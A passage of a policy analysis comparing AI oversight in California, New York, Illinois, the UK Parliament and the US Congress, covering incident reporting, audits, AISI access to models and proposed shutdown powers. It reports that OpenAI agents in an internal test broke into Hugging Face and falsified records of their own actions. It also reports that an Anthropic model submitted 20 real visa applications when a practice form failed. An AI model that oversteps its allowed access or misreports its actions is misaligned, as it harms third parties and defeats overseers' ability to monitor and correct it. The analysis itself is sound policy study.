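The audits bring Illinois closest to police-patrol oversight, but the developer picks and pays the auditor. At a California Senate hearing in October, Rif Saurous of METR said that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs so that the labs keep working with them, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. METR had described the same pressure after its visits to OpenAI. A legal duty to hire an auditor solves part of this problem because the company can no longer refuse to have one, but it can still replace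 a critical auditor with a friendlier one.

The fines look small for companies of this size. A developer that only just qualifies as large would lose at most 0.2 percent of its yearly revenue for a single first violation, while the EU can fine model developers up to 3 percent. Bad publicity and the threat of a lawsuit probably matter more to these companies.

### An unreleased model in an internal test

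The Hugging Face attack is a hard case for all these laws because it began in an internal test and involved an unreleased model. For that reason, the EU AI Act and the AI Kill Switch Act might not cover it. SB 53 has no exemption for internal testing or unreleased models. It covers a model as soon as its training passes the computing threshold, and the state's reporting system must record whether an incident involved internal use.

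SB 53 has a different gap, in how much harm it requires. Two of its four kinds of critical safety incident, loss of control and theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), count only if someone dies or is injured. A third kind is harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. An unsupervised cyberattack can qualify, but the threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage rules out the attack on Hugging Face.

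The last kind comes closer. It covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, except in a test designed to provoke such deception. OpenAI was testing hacking ability, and METR found agents that had falsified records of their own actions. But the deception must also demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", and OpenAI could have argued that agents trying to cheat on a test did not meet that standard. State officials said the incident fell below the reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

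No state law required a report in July. California's did not cover the incident, and New York's and Illinois's were not yet in force. Even if they had been, they probably would not have helped much, because a shorter deadline matters only when an incident has to be reported. The New York definition in IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* matches California's almost word for word, and Illinois also follows California closely.

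The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed might well have required OpenAI to report the break-in at Hugging Face. According to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, that version covered events suggesting that a model could cause critical harm, including a model acting on its own "other than at the request of a user". The developer would have had 72 hours to tell New York's attorney general and its homeland security division. If OpenAI had discovered the attack on 11 July, the day it began, its report would have been due on 14 July, two days before Hugging Face announced the break-in. California's 15-day deadline would have fallen on 26 July, after OpenAI had already told the public. New York dropped the wording about models acting on their own when it aligned its law with California's.

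A broad definition also has drawbacks, because agents often do things that no user requested, and most of these are harmless. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model meant to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August. The department processed none of them, and Anthropic reported the episode itself. An emergency office has little use for an urgent notice about each such case, but a legislature deciding whether to change the law would want to know how often they happen. SB 53's yearly report would not include them.

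### Enforcement and the first revisions

California does not appear to have brought a case under SB 53. When the state sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face attack, it accused the company of creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. That law is a general ban on unfair, unlawful or fraudulent business practices. The state wants the court to impose penalties and make OpenAI change how it operates, Lecher (2026) reports in *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem every major lab has identified.

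Attorney General Rob Bonta called the attack "only one of 80 known incidents". The state has published no incident figures under SB 53, and the first yearly report is not due until January, according to California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. Quite possibly, the yearly report will include none of the 80 incidents.

Almost everyone involved now wants to change the law. OpenAI, which had raised concerns about SB 53 before it passed, called in August for California to expand its safeguards (Chen, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, 2026). On 18 September Newsom ordered a two-month review by outside experts. The experts were to consider, among other things, redefining critical incidents to include a loss of control like the one in July (Random Lengths News, *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”*, 2026).

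The resulting proposals go much further than a new definition. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) calls for safety standards set by the state, mandatory outside testing from training onwards, and a power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could also limit the use of AI to design its successors. According to CalMatters, the deadline for incident reports would fall from 15 days to 48 hours, state officials might assign auditors to companies, and contractors and former employees would gain whistleblower protection.

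Much of this resembles SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024, and Wiener maintains that the governor should have signed it. He may be right about the shutdown duty and the audits. But SB 1047 might not have prevented the attack, because OpenAI had trouble in July noticing what its agents were doing, and it needed to notice before it could shut them down.

Legislators can introduce bills when they return to Sacramento on 7 December, almost five months after the attack. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra will decide whether to sign them, because Newsom is about to leave office. In September, Wiener, along with Alex Bores and Daniel Didech, who wrote the New York and Illinois laws, had already asked the leading companies to negotiate a safety pact among themselves. They did not want to rely on legislation alone because AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act, according to KTVU's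 *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026).

### A federal ceiling or a federal floor

Congress could override all three laws. Federal law prevails over state law where the two conflict, and Congress can bar states from regulating a subject at all, which is called preemption. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed the provision on 1 July by 99 votes to 1.

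President Trump then tried to restrain state AI laws without Congress. His executive order of 11 December 2025 relied on Justice Department lawsuits and the threat of withholding federal broadband money. A president cannot repeal a state law by order, so the lawsuits would have to succeed. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order, and Illinois passed its law the following spring, so the order evidently did not deter either state.

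The remaining dispute is whether a federal law should set a ceiling, which would bar states from making stricter rules, or a floor, which would let states add to a federal minimum. Newsom wants Congress to adopt California's approach as a floor, according to The Tribune's *California Governor issues Executive Order to hasten AI safeguards and “kill-switch” framework*.

Supporters of a ceiling argue that companies should not have to follow a different law in every state. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, describes the New York act as yet another separate standard. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as similar enough to amount to a national standard already. The second reading fits the present laws better, because a company that reports within 72 hours and hires an auditor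 will satisfy most of what all three require. The extra paperwork is modest for a business with $500 million in revenue.

The argument for a ceiling is stronger against California's new proposals. A report sent to Sacramento places no burden on people in other states, but an order to shut down a model could cut off users across the country who have no vote in California.

A federal ceiling would also prevent states from correcting any mistakes in it. In February 2026 Wiener said that SB 53 would make a good national standard. If Congress had enacted it as a ceiling that month, the gap in its definition of an incident would have applied nationwide, and after July California would have had to wait for Congress to close the gap. With a federal floor, California could amend its own law and other states could copy the amendment.

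California's Legislature could lose its incident reports even without preemption. SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services accept a federal reporting system in place of the state's if it is at least as strict, even if it sends nothing to California. New York's law has a similar clause. In October a White House task force told developers to disclose incidents immediately and put a senior Pentagon official in charge of designing a process, according to Hoefer. If that process became strict enough for California to accept, companies could send their reports to Washington instead, and the office might have little left to summarize for the Legislature each January.

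## The UK Parliament and the AI Security Institute

In November 2023 the British government set up the AI Safety Institute to test the most advanced AI models, without asking Parliament to pass a law. Ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2025. It began inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and now belongs to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister. *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026), describes its main job as testing models before and after release. Developers allow this testing voluntarily. Members of Parliament (MPs) have since questioned the institute, written to it and reported on it, but they have never had a statutory mandate to measure it against.

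### What Parliament can do without an act

Ministers hold contract design and screening, two of the four controls that Kiewiet and McCubbins listed. They wrote the institute's mandate, and its founding document, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, was published under the name of Michelle Donelan, then the technology secretary. The government also chooses the institute's leaders. In September 2026, the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced a new vice-chair, whose appointment needed no vote in Parliament.

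That leaves Parliament mostly with monitoring. MPs and members of the House of Lords can send ministers written questions, and select committees can invite officials to give evidence. Both methods let Parliament scrutinise the institute only indirectly, because by convention civil servants who appear before a committee speak for their minister. A committee can order a witness to attend, but it has no practical way to punish a refusal. In 2019 the Commons found Dominic Cummings, a political campaigner, in contempt for refusing to give evidence, but only reprimanded him.

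Parliament has little control over the institute's budget either. The Commons approves spending department by department, so it has no separate vote on AISI. The institute has about eight times the budget of its American counterpart, which gets roughly $10 million a year, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). That puts AISI's budget at around $80 million, which ministers could double or halve without a vote on the institute itself.

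The lack of a mandate also makes the institute's results hard to judge. *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2025), a written answer to an MP, reported in October 2025 that AISI had tested over 30 models since its creation. An MP cannot tell whether that is a good result. If an act required the institute to test every model above a certain size before its British release, a committee could ask how many models had qualified, how many the institute had missed and why. AISI currently has no legal duties, so it would breach none whether it had tested 30 models out of 35 or 30 out of 300.

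An act could put AISI on a statutory footing without letting it compel anyone. It could give the institute duties and stop a minister from abolishing it, while access to models stayed voluntary. Parliament could also give the institute a right to demand access, or let a public body block a model's release. British politicians have proposed all of these, and a promise of "legislation" can mean any of them.

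### The first report and the promised bill

Within seven months of the institute's creation, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024) expressed concern that AISI had been unable to test some developers' models before release. Leading companies had agreed to such testing at a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The committee wanted the government to name any developer that refused, which is one of the few sanctions available when a commitment has no legal force.

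The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published its findings on 28 May 2024, during a general election campaign, in the last report of that Parliament. Its press notice, *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*, addressed the recommendations to whoever won. The timing was poor because the members who had taken the evidence could not press the government for a response. The new Labour government did not reply until January 2025.

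The government's reply to the committee was encouraging. Labour had promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models, first in its manifesto and then, in similar terms, in the King's Speech of July 2024, which set out the government's plans for new laws. According to the Society for Computers and Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025), ministers now agreed that AI needed its own legislation and said they would consult on it shortly. They also said they would put AISI on a statutory footing, but the aim was to strengthen its voluntary work with developers, so even the promised law might not have given the institute a right to see a model.

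Within weeks ministers changed the institute's remit themselves. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, announced its new name at a security conference in Munich. Ten days later he wrote to Chi Onwurah, the new chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, that the institute would concentrate on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime (Kyle, 2025). It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, which his department was dealing with elsewhere. He had also told the institute to take a leading role in testing open as well as closed models, and had set up a team on criminal misuse.

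Kyle gave a reasonable account of the change and promised to keep both Houses informed. But Onwurah's committee learned of the decision after he had made it public, and the committee had nothing to approve or reject. If an act had listed bias among the institute's duties, Kyle would have had to ask Parliament to amend it, and anyone harmed by the omission might have gone to court.

Ministers then gradually stopped mentioning the promised bill in their answers. On 31 March 2025 the junior technology minister, Feryal Clark, still told an MP that the government was clear in its ambition to legislate on the most powerful systems (Clark (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*). An MP later asked whether the government would give AISI statutory powers. Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, replied on 18 July that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems "at the point of use", without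 saying yes or no. Lloyd (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, gave the House of Lords much the same answer that October.

Regulating AI at the point of use makes sense for hiring software or a medical device, where a regulator already knows the setting and the harm, but it does not help with an agent that breaks out of a developer's laboratory, because the model has no users at that stage. After the Hugging Face attack, Britain's data protection regulator said only that it was monitoring developments and in regular contact with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to ITPro's *Reports*.

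Other parts of Parliament also continued to press the government. In a Lords debate in June 2026, one peer quoted the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, which had called the government's approach "chronically insufficient" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The Joint Committee on Human Rights, which draws its members from both Houses, questioned the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, that February and published its own report in September. Narayan told the committee that the country would benefit from AI only if people trusted it enough to adopt it, according to UK Parliament's transcript.

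An MP who does not want to wait for ministers can introduce a private member's bill, as Labour's Alex Sobel has done on AI. Such bills seldom become law, or even reach a final vote, without the government's support, because ministers control most of the Commons timetable. In California, by contrast, Scott Wiener could get a bill through the legislature and make the governor decide whether to veto it.

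Rough reports that by October 2026 the government had still not introduced its bill. Parliament had given ministers one relevant power in the Crime and Policing Act 2026, which let them make regulations on AI safety, particularly on illegal AI-generated content, but they had not used it.

### September 2026

In July 2026 the Business and Trade Committee asked to meet AISI for an inquiry into AI and the workforce. Nobody confirmed the request for almost two months, and the date the institute then offered fell in the party conference recess, when MPs would be away. On 7 September the committee's chair, the Labour MP Liam Byrne, wrote to the institute's director, Henry de Zoete: "This is not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament." He asked for a reply within eight days and copied the letter to Narayan (Byrne 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*).

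AISI had a busy summer, and there is no sign that it was hiding anything. Still, a committee chair from the governing party waited most of that time for a meeting with a public body and could do little more than complain.

An act would not have guaranteed better treatment. In a letter to Narayan on 4 September, Onwurah asked whether voluntary commitments were still enough after the Hugging Face attack (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). She also asked how Matt Clifford could remain chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research, while taking a senior lobbying role at Anthropic. Parliament had created ARIA by an act in 2022, but Onwurah was still questioning this arrangement after it had been announced.

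By then Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1, on 1 September, without letting AISI test it first, although it had given access to similar American bodies. AISI had never before missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. De Zoete wrote to Byrne that no organization outside the United States had received the model, and that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

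The problem spread three weeks later, on 22 September, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share these models with AISI until American authorities had tested them. A senior US official said this was the policy for every new frontier model. AISI had long known that a company might refuse it access, but this time another government had asked for the delay, and the companies had cooperated with AISI for years.

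On 12 October Narayan announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but he did not name them all. He was confident about access but warned that anyone who relies on another country's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. The institute had apparently regained access through diplomacy and could presumably lose it again the same way.

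Parliament could have made testing by AISI a condition of selling a model in the UK, but this would have helped only partly. Anthropic and OpenAI would have had to choose between delaying their British launches and going against the White House. They might well have delayed. Britain would then have kept untested models off its market, but AISI would have learned nothing about them.

Byrne's committee also asked for the government's policy. On 23 September Narayan (2026) replied that he had not written to Cabinet colleagues about AI regulation the week before. To explain the government's approach, he enclosed an article he had published in the Times. He said he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

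### The hearing of 13 October

AISI finally appeared in public before Byrne's committee on 13 October. By then, the committee had been renamed the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee after a reorganization of government departments. It formally examines the business department, but AISI now answers to the Cabinet Office, although Narayan is a minister in both. When ministers move a body between departments, it may fall outside the main remit of the committee that knows it best.

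The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee deliberately ordered the three panels on the witness list for *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026). Researchers came first, including Daniel Kokotajlo and Steven Adler, both formerly of OpenAI. Policy executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta followed an hour later, so members could put the researchers' criticisms to them immediately. De Zoete and two senior civil servants came last. All four companies attended without a summons, though none sent its chief executive. A fortnight earlier, the US Senate had been unable to get OpenAI to attend voluntarily.

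The companies disagreed about regulation. Lord Booth-Smith of Anthropic wanted mandatory rules. Tom Duff Gordon of OpenAI wanted some mandatory elements, starting with incident reporting. Owen Larter of Google DeepMind would not endorse a binding framework and talked about standards instead. Rob Sherman of Meta praised Britain's existing regulators. These accounts come from Infobae's *OpenAI y Anthropic le pidieron al Parlamento británico que los regule* (2026).

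Duff Gordon cited OpenAI's decision to drop the release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns as evidence that the company was not "racing to the bottom" (LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told*). The decision shows that a company can withhold a model voluntarily. But OpenAI ran the tests, chose the standard and decided that the model had failed, and another company might have released the same model.

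Members also asked what would happen if AISI or the intelligence services warned that a model was dangerous. Booth-Smith said Anthropic would withdraw it if the evidence was convincing. Duff Gordon said OpenAI would treat the warning as a top priority and could halt the model's training or release. TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI* reports that both added they could not always switch off a model running on another company's computers. These promises have no legal force, but they are on the public record, so if a company later ignores a warning from AISI, the committee can recall the same witness and quote the earlier answer.

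The officials' evidence was the most useful for deciding what Parliament should do next. De Zoete acknowledged that AISI could not stop a company from releasing a model that the institute considered dangerous. He said that the institute does not certify, approve or reject models. Cat Little, the most senior official in the Cabinet Office, confirmed that the whole regime was voluntary for the moment.

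Byrne told Wired that he wanted the hearing to expose the differences between the companies and show that voluntary self-regulation could not be trusted. He had made up his mind beforehand, which is a reason to treat his summary of the day with some caution, but it does not weaken the officials' admissions, which went against the government's interest.

The next day the committee opened a long-term inquiry with no fixed end. It will take evidence on particular questions as they arise, publish short reports and track whether ministers and companies keep their commitments, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). The usual committee inquiry ends when its report comes out, so this one is closer to police-patrol oversight.

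### Ten gaps and a new regulator

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), its first report from the inquiry, on 18 November, five weeks after the hearing. The report praises AISI's work as "invaluable" but stresses that AISI is not a regulator. The committee believes voluntary cooperation cannot guarantee that AISI sees a model before release, that companies disclose incidents, or that anyone acts when AISI and a developer disagree about a model's safety. It lists ten gaps in British safeguards. The table pairs them with the committee's remedies, most of which come from the Society for Computers and Law's account.

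| Gap | What the committee wants |
|---|---|
| No definition of unacceptable harms and risks | Ministers set the limits, using evidence from AISI |
| No legal power to get access to models | Developers of designated high-risk systems give independent evaluators meaningful access |
| No independent check on developers' safety claims | A regulator can require one |
| Weak controls on training, testing, internal use and containment | The regulator can pause high-risk training and testing |
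| No required safety evidence before release | A mandatory assessment, repeated after any material change |
| No duty to report incidents and near misses | Mandatory incident reporting |
| No power to stop a release | The regulator can delay or ban a release and suspend a service |
| Weak safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse | Stronger safeguards, and international cooperation on such releases |
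| Inadequate liability and redress | Clear responsibility along the supply chain, and routes to redress |
| Weak protection for whistleblowers | Protected channels for raising concerns |

The fourth gap concerns incidents like the July attack on Hugging Face, which might fall under the testing exemptions in the EU AI Act and the proposed AI Kill Switch Act. The committee wants British safeguards to apply while a company is still developing a system. It was writing after the attack, when it was easy to see the weakness of a law that applies only once a system is released.

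The eighth gap is the hardest for any British law to close. Chinese developers increasingly publish their models' weights, so anyone can download and run the models. Even if a regulator orders a company to suspend a service, it cannot remove copies already downloaded to thousands of private computers. The committee acknowledges that most leading developers are based in the United States and China, beyond British jurisdiction, which is one reason it also wants an international convention.

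To close the gaps, the committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator separate from AISI. The regulator could demand evidence, pause training and block releases, while AISI would continue testing and advising. Keeping the two separate would help AISI retain some of the trust it has built, because the people studying a model's weaknesses would not also decide the penalty.

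One weakness of the plan is that a regulator without its own experts has to rely on someone else's account of the technology, as the FAA's experience with Boeing shows. The new regulator would either depend on AISI or compete with it for the same few specialists, at public-sector salaries. Developers would also know that what they showed AISI could reach the regulator, so separation might preserve less trust than the committee hopes. The plan would still be better than leaving the regulator with only the companies as a technical source.

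The committee also wants ministers to decide how much risk is acceptable, because they answer to Parliament. At present each developer sets its own threshold and judges whether its model meets it, much as California's SB 53 allows. AISI would supply the technical evidence and the regulator would enforce the limits. Companies, the public and Parliament should be able to find out who set a limit, on what evidence and how to challenge it.

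This is more democratic than leaving the decision to a company's safety team, but ministers have interests too. In a Commons debate on AI safety in December 2025, the government promised new AI growth zones as well as public protection (Parallel Parliament, 2025). A minister courting investment may prefer a lenient limit. If the bill let ministers set the limits by regulation, Parliament could normally approve or reject them but not amend them, which is roughly the European Parliament's position on the computing threshold.

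### The case for leaving AISI as it is

A non-statutory institute can start work quickly. AISI tested more than 30 models in its first two years, less time than the EU took to bring its AI Act into force. In May 2026 the European Commission was still asking Anthropic for access to Mythos, despite the AI Act. Until that September, Anthropic had included AISI in every round of pre-release testing, although the institute had no statutory basis. In August Narayan told Reuters that only Britain and the United States had such access, and that he cared more about public safety than about "obsessing only with the mechanism".

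AISI has also hired people whom governments rarely get. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with bringing top technical staff into government for less than the private sector pays. They also say that its evaluations found dozens of vulnerabilities and that safety nonprofits around the world use its tools. Researchers may prefer working in a laboratory to working in an enforcement agency, and companies may be more willing to discuss a model's faults with an institute that cannot fine them.

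There is also a reasonable argument for waiting. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* accepts that Britain may eventually need a regulator for frontier AI, but describes a debate over whether to create one soon or leave it to a later bill because safety standards and the science behind them are still immature. An act passed in 2023 might have written into law testing methods that were out of date by 2025.

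The speed argument was strong in 2023 but is much weaker now that the institute exists, since an act could confirm it without interrupting its work. Recruitment does not depend on the lack of a statute either, because Parliament could write flexible pay and hiring rules into one. The trust argument is also weaker, because two of the four companies at the October hearing asked for some binding rules. The remaining risk is that a badly drafted law would turn a cooperative relationship into a legalistic one, in which companies hand over only what the act requires. The committee's separate regulator is a sensible attempt to limit that risk.

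Cavanaugh and Camilleri think AISI's model of relying on early access is under threat, and want the institute to prove its value beyond its relationships with the leading developers. That would make sense with or without a new law, because the White House was able to interrupt those relationships with a request.

### The government's position since the report

Ministers have moved closer to legislation but have not committed to the committee's bill. "We will legislate wherever necessary," Narayan said in an October speech reported in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. The government has also announced a team to respond to incidents involving AI agents.

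On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, appeared before the Liaison Committee, which consists of the chairs of the other select committees. He read out parts of a letter he had just received from AISI. LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* reports that the institute believed, though it was highly uncertain, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. Burnham had asked the institute to publish the letter. MPs heard AISI's most serious warning because the prime minister chose to share it, and a less worried prime minister could have kept it private.

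Burnham called for international agreement on four "guardrails", including prompt incident reports and independent checks on developers. He wants the G20 group of large economies to adopt them as a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027. He will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI, and AISI will draft international standards for discussion, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Several of these aims match the committee's. But Burnham asked the companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with evaluations, so the domestic arrangement remains voluntary. Twelve days earlier, the committee had warned that pursuing an international agreement must not delay safeguards at home.

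The government does not appear to have replied formally to *Guardrails for growth*. By convention it has two months, which gives it until 18 January 2027. A new bill would then have to wait for the next session and pass both Houses.

Ministers have a quicker option in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which had reached the House of Lords by October. They are considering using it to require reports of serious AI incidents and near misses, much as EU legislators added a ban on nudity apps to a bill already in progress. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute fears that the duty to report might fall only on the victims, the operators of essential services. A hospital would then have to report that rogue agents had broken into its systems, but the agents' developer would not have to.

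## The US Congress and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation

AISI's American counterpart also began without its own law. In November 2023 President Biden's administration set up the US AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops technical standards. President Trump's administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. Congress did not vote on either decision, but it has more ways to take control than the British Parliament has. It limits the center's spending, and its members can write and pass bills without waiting for the executive. In June 2026 a House committee approved a bill to establish CAISI in law, and other members have proposed binding powers over AI companies. By early December none of these bills had become law.

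### How the executive changed the institute

The original institute relied on companies' promises to share details of their models and follow its guidelines. Under Trump, it kept its voluntary agreements but got a new mission statement, as MeriTalk noted. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told it to focus on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, assess foreign AI systems, and resist foreign rules that burden American companies. Lutnick could announce this without asking Congress, much as Peter Kyle had redirected AISI four months earlier.

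Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 directed agencies to design a framework for giving the government early access to the most advanced models. According to MeriTalk, developers may give the government access for up to 30 days before they share a model with other trusted partners. The order explicitly does not authorize mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. A developer can therefore decline, and a later president can cancel the arrangement. Companies may still find it hard to refuse in practice, as the White House's September request to keep new models from AISI showed.

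The center was poorly prepared to do the testing. In April the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and NIST's head has been acting director since. *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported Fall's resignation on 21 July, the day OpenAI admitted that its models had attacked Hugging Face.

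By November the executive had renamed the center again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and the center had stopped publishing its research. Its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to two former officials quoted anonymously in PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). Critics fear that the White House will soften the center's findings to please the industry, while others think that being closer to the president could bring the center influence and money. The arrangement could also make it harder for Congress to learn who changed a finding and why, because presidents of both parties have claimed that their close advisers need not testify to committees.

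### Ten, twenty or a hundred million dollars

Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the center in fiscal 2026. This gives Congress a form of advance control that the House of Commons lacks over AISI. But the $10 million is a maximum, so the Commerce Department could spend less.

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican with a graduate degree in AI, introduced the AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363) on 18 June. The House Science Committee approved it 29 to 0 a week later, according to its *Full Committee Markup*. The bill would authorize $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year and could appropriate less.

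Obernolte called the $20 million in his own bill "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). He then withdrew the amendment, saying that nobody could yet know exactly how much the center needed. The committee's chairman, Babin, suggested in *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup* that even the proposed increases might be too small, but he did not want the authorization to endanger the bill's progress. The committee approved the $20 million.

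Obernolte also withdrew an amendment on hiring. The bill lets CAISI hire at most 15 scientists and engineers outside the normal federal hiring and pay rules. That is less than half the size of the EU AI Office's model evaluation unit. CAISI could hire others under the normal rules, but probably few of the specialists whom AI companies also want.

### What the bill would fix in law

A statute would stop a commerce secretary from abolishing the center or dropping its main duties. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), the version the committee took up, lists these duties: evaluating American and foreign AI systems, helping develop voluntary standards, and comparing US capabilities with those of adversaries. The center would test a developer's model for national security risks under a voluntary agreement. The bill gives the center no power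 to make or enforce rules.

Under the bill, the executive branch would keep much of its discretion. The commerce secretary would appoint the director without a Senate vote, and the center would decide within 180 days which AI systems count as "covered". The bill would also rename the center the Center for AI Security and Innovation, although one of the bill's headings still uses the 2025 name.

CAISI would need a company's consent to publish what the company told it, and no federal, state or local government could use that information to regulate the related activity. This should make developers more candid. But if a company showed CAISI evidence of a dangerous flaw, a regulator would apparently have to establish the flaw from another source before acting on it. The British committee's plan, by contrast, would let a regulator use AISI's evidence.

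The law would expire after five years. If Congress enacted it in December 2026, it would lapse in December 2031, about three months into the last fiscal year for which it authorizes money. Congress would have to decide by then whether the center was still useful. This is a sensible precaution because the field may look very different in 2031.

### Reports to Congress, and questions from it

Under the bill, the commerce secretary would send an annual report to the House Science Committee and the Senate Commerce Committee within 90 days of the president's budget. It would cover the center's budget, its staff shortages, and the new AI capabilities that matter most for national security. It would also set out goals and metrics for judging the center's work, though the center would largely write these itself. Members of the British Parliament have no such goals or metrics for AISI. The bill does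 not require the center to report how many models it tested or which companies refused.

Legislators would learn more from two amendments by Democrats if the results appeared in the annual report. Bill Foster's amendment requires work on standards for AI agents, while George Whitesides's requires the center to track how far AI systems are doing AI research on their own. The bill also allows, but does not require, the secretary to commission a study of whether the center should become a separate agency within the department. The two committees would receive any such study within 30 days.

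The bill would not have prevented the center's recent silence, because the director "may" publish an evaluation but is not required to. The director could also send assessments directly to the National Security Council and the White House science office, while the secretary would write the report to Congress. White House officials could therefore read a worrying assessment months before the committees learned of it.

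Congress has done little ex post questioning of CAISI so far. The Science Committee's January 2026 hearing with Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, was mostly about American innovation and competition with China. *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press story carried by La Nación, reports that members of Congress began asking in August why the center had stopped publishing its safety reports. The center was still not publishing in November, and there seems to have been no public explanation. Without a new statute, a committee could subpoena the unpublished evaluations, or Congress could make part of next year's funding conditional on publication.

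### The FRONTIER Act

H.R. 9363 deals only with the institute. Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, also wrote a bill to regulate the companies. Obernolte introduced it on 23 July as H.R. 9925. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses the same computing threshold as California's SB 53, but sorts developers by what they spend on AI as well as by revenue. A "large" developer has had over $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past three years. A "very large" one has had over $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion.

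Every large developer would have to publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor each year to check that it had followed the framework. Very large developers would also need a government-licensed organization to judge whether the framework was good enough. The test would be whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. These verifiers would send reports to the company and the government at the same time, at least every six months.

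A developer would still choose and pay its verifier, so the pressure that METR described would remain. To counter it, the bill would require a verifier to show that it is independent of the AI industry, unlike the Boeing employees who certified the 737 MAX for the FAA. A verifier could also lose its license if it approved a model that turned out to be inadequately protected. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, would report each year on whether the verifiers were actually independent.

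Developers would have to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having reason to believe that one had occurred. The definition includes "loss of control" of a model and, unlike California's, does not require death or injury. It has no general exemption for tests or unreleased models. The attack on Hugging Face would therefore probably have counted. If OpenAI's security alert of 27 June had started the 72-hour period, its report would have been due on 30 June, 11 days before the attack began. OpenAI could have argued that suspicious activity is not yet a loss of control, a term the bill does not define.

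The reports would go to a new under secretary of commerce for AI security, whom the commerce secretary would appoint. Congress would receive a yearly summary without company names, starting by January 2028. State attorneys general could sign up to receive the original reports, so a state official might learn of an incident long before the congressional committees that oversee the under secretary.

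The commerce secretary could also act before any harm occurred, by suspending or restricting the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill uses the same thresholds of casualties and damage to define a catastrophe as SB 53. The secretary could issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days on a preliminary judgment. A final order would require written findings and last 90 days, and could be renewed only on new findings. Violations could cost $10 million a day.

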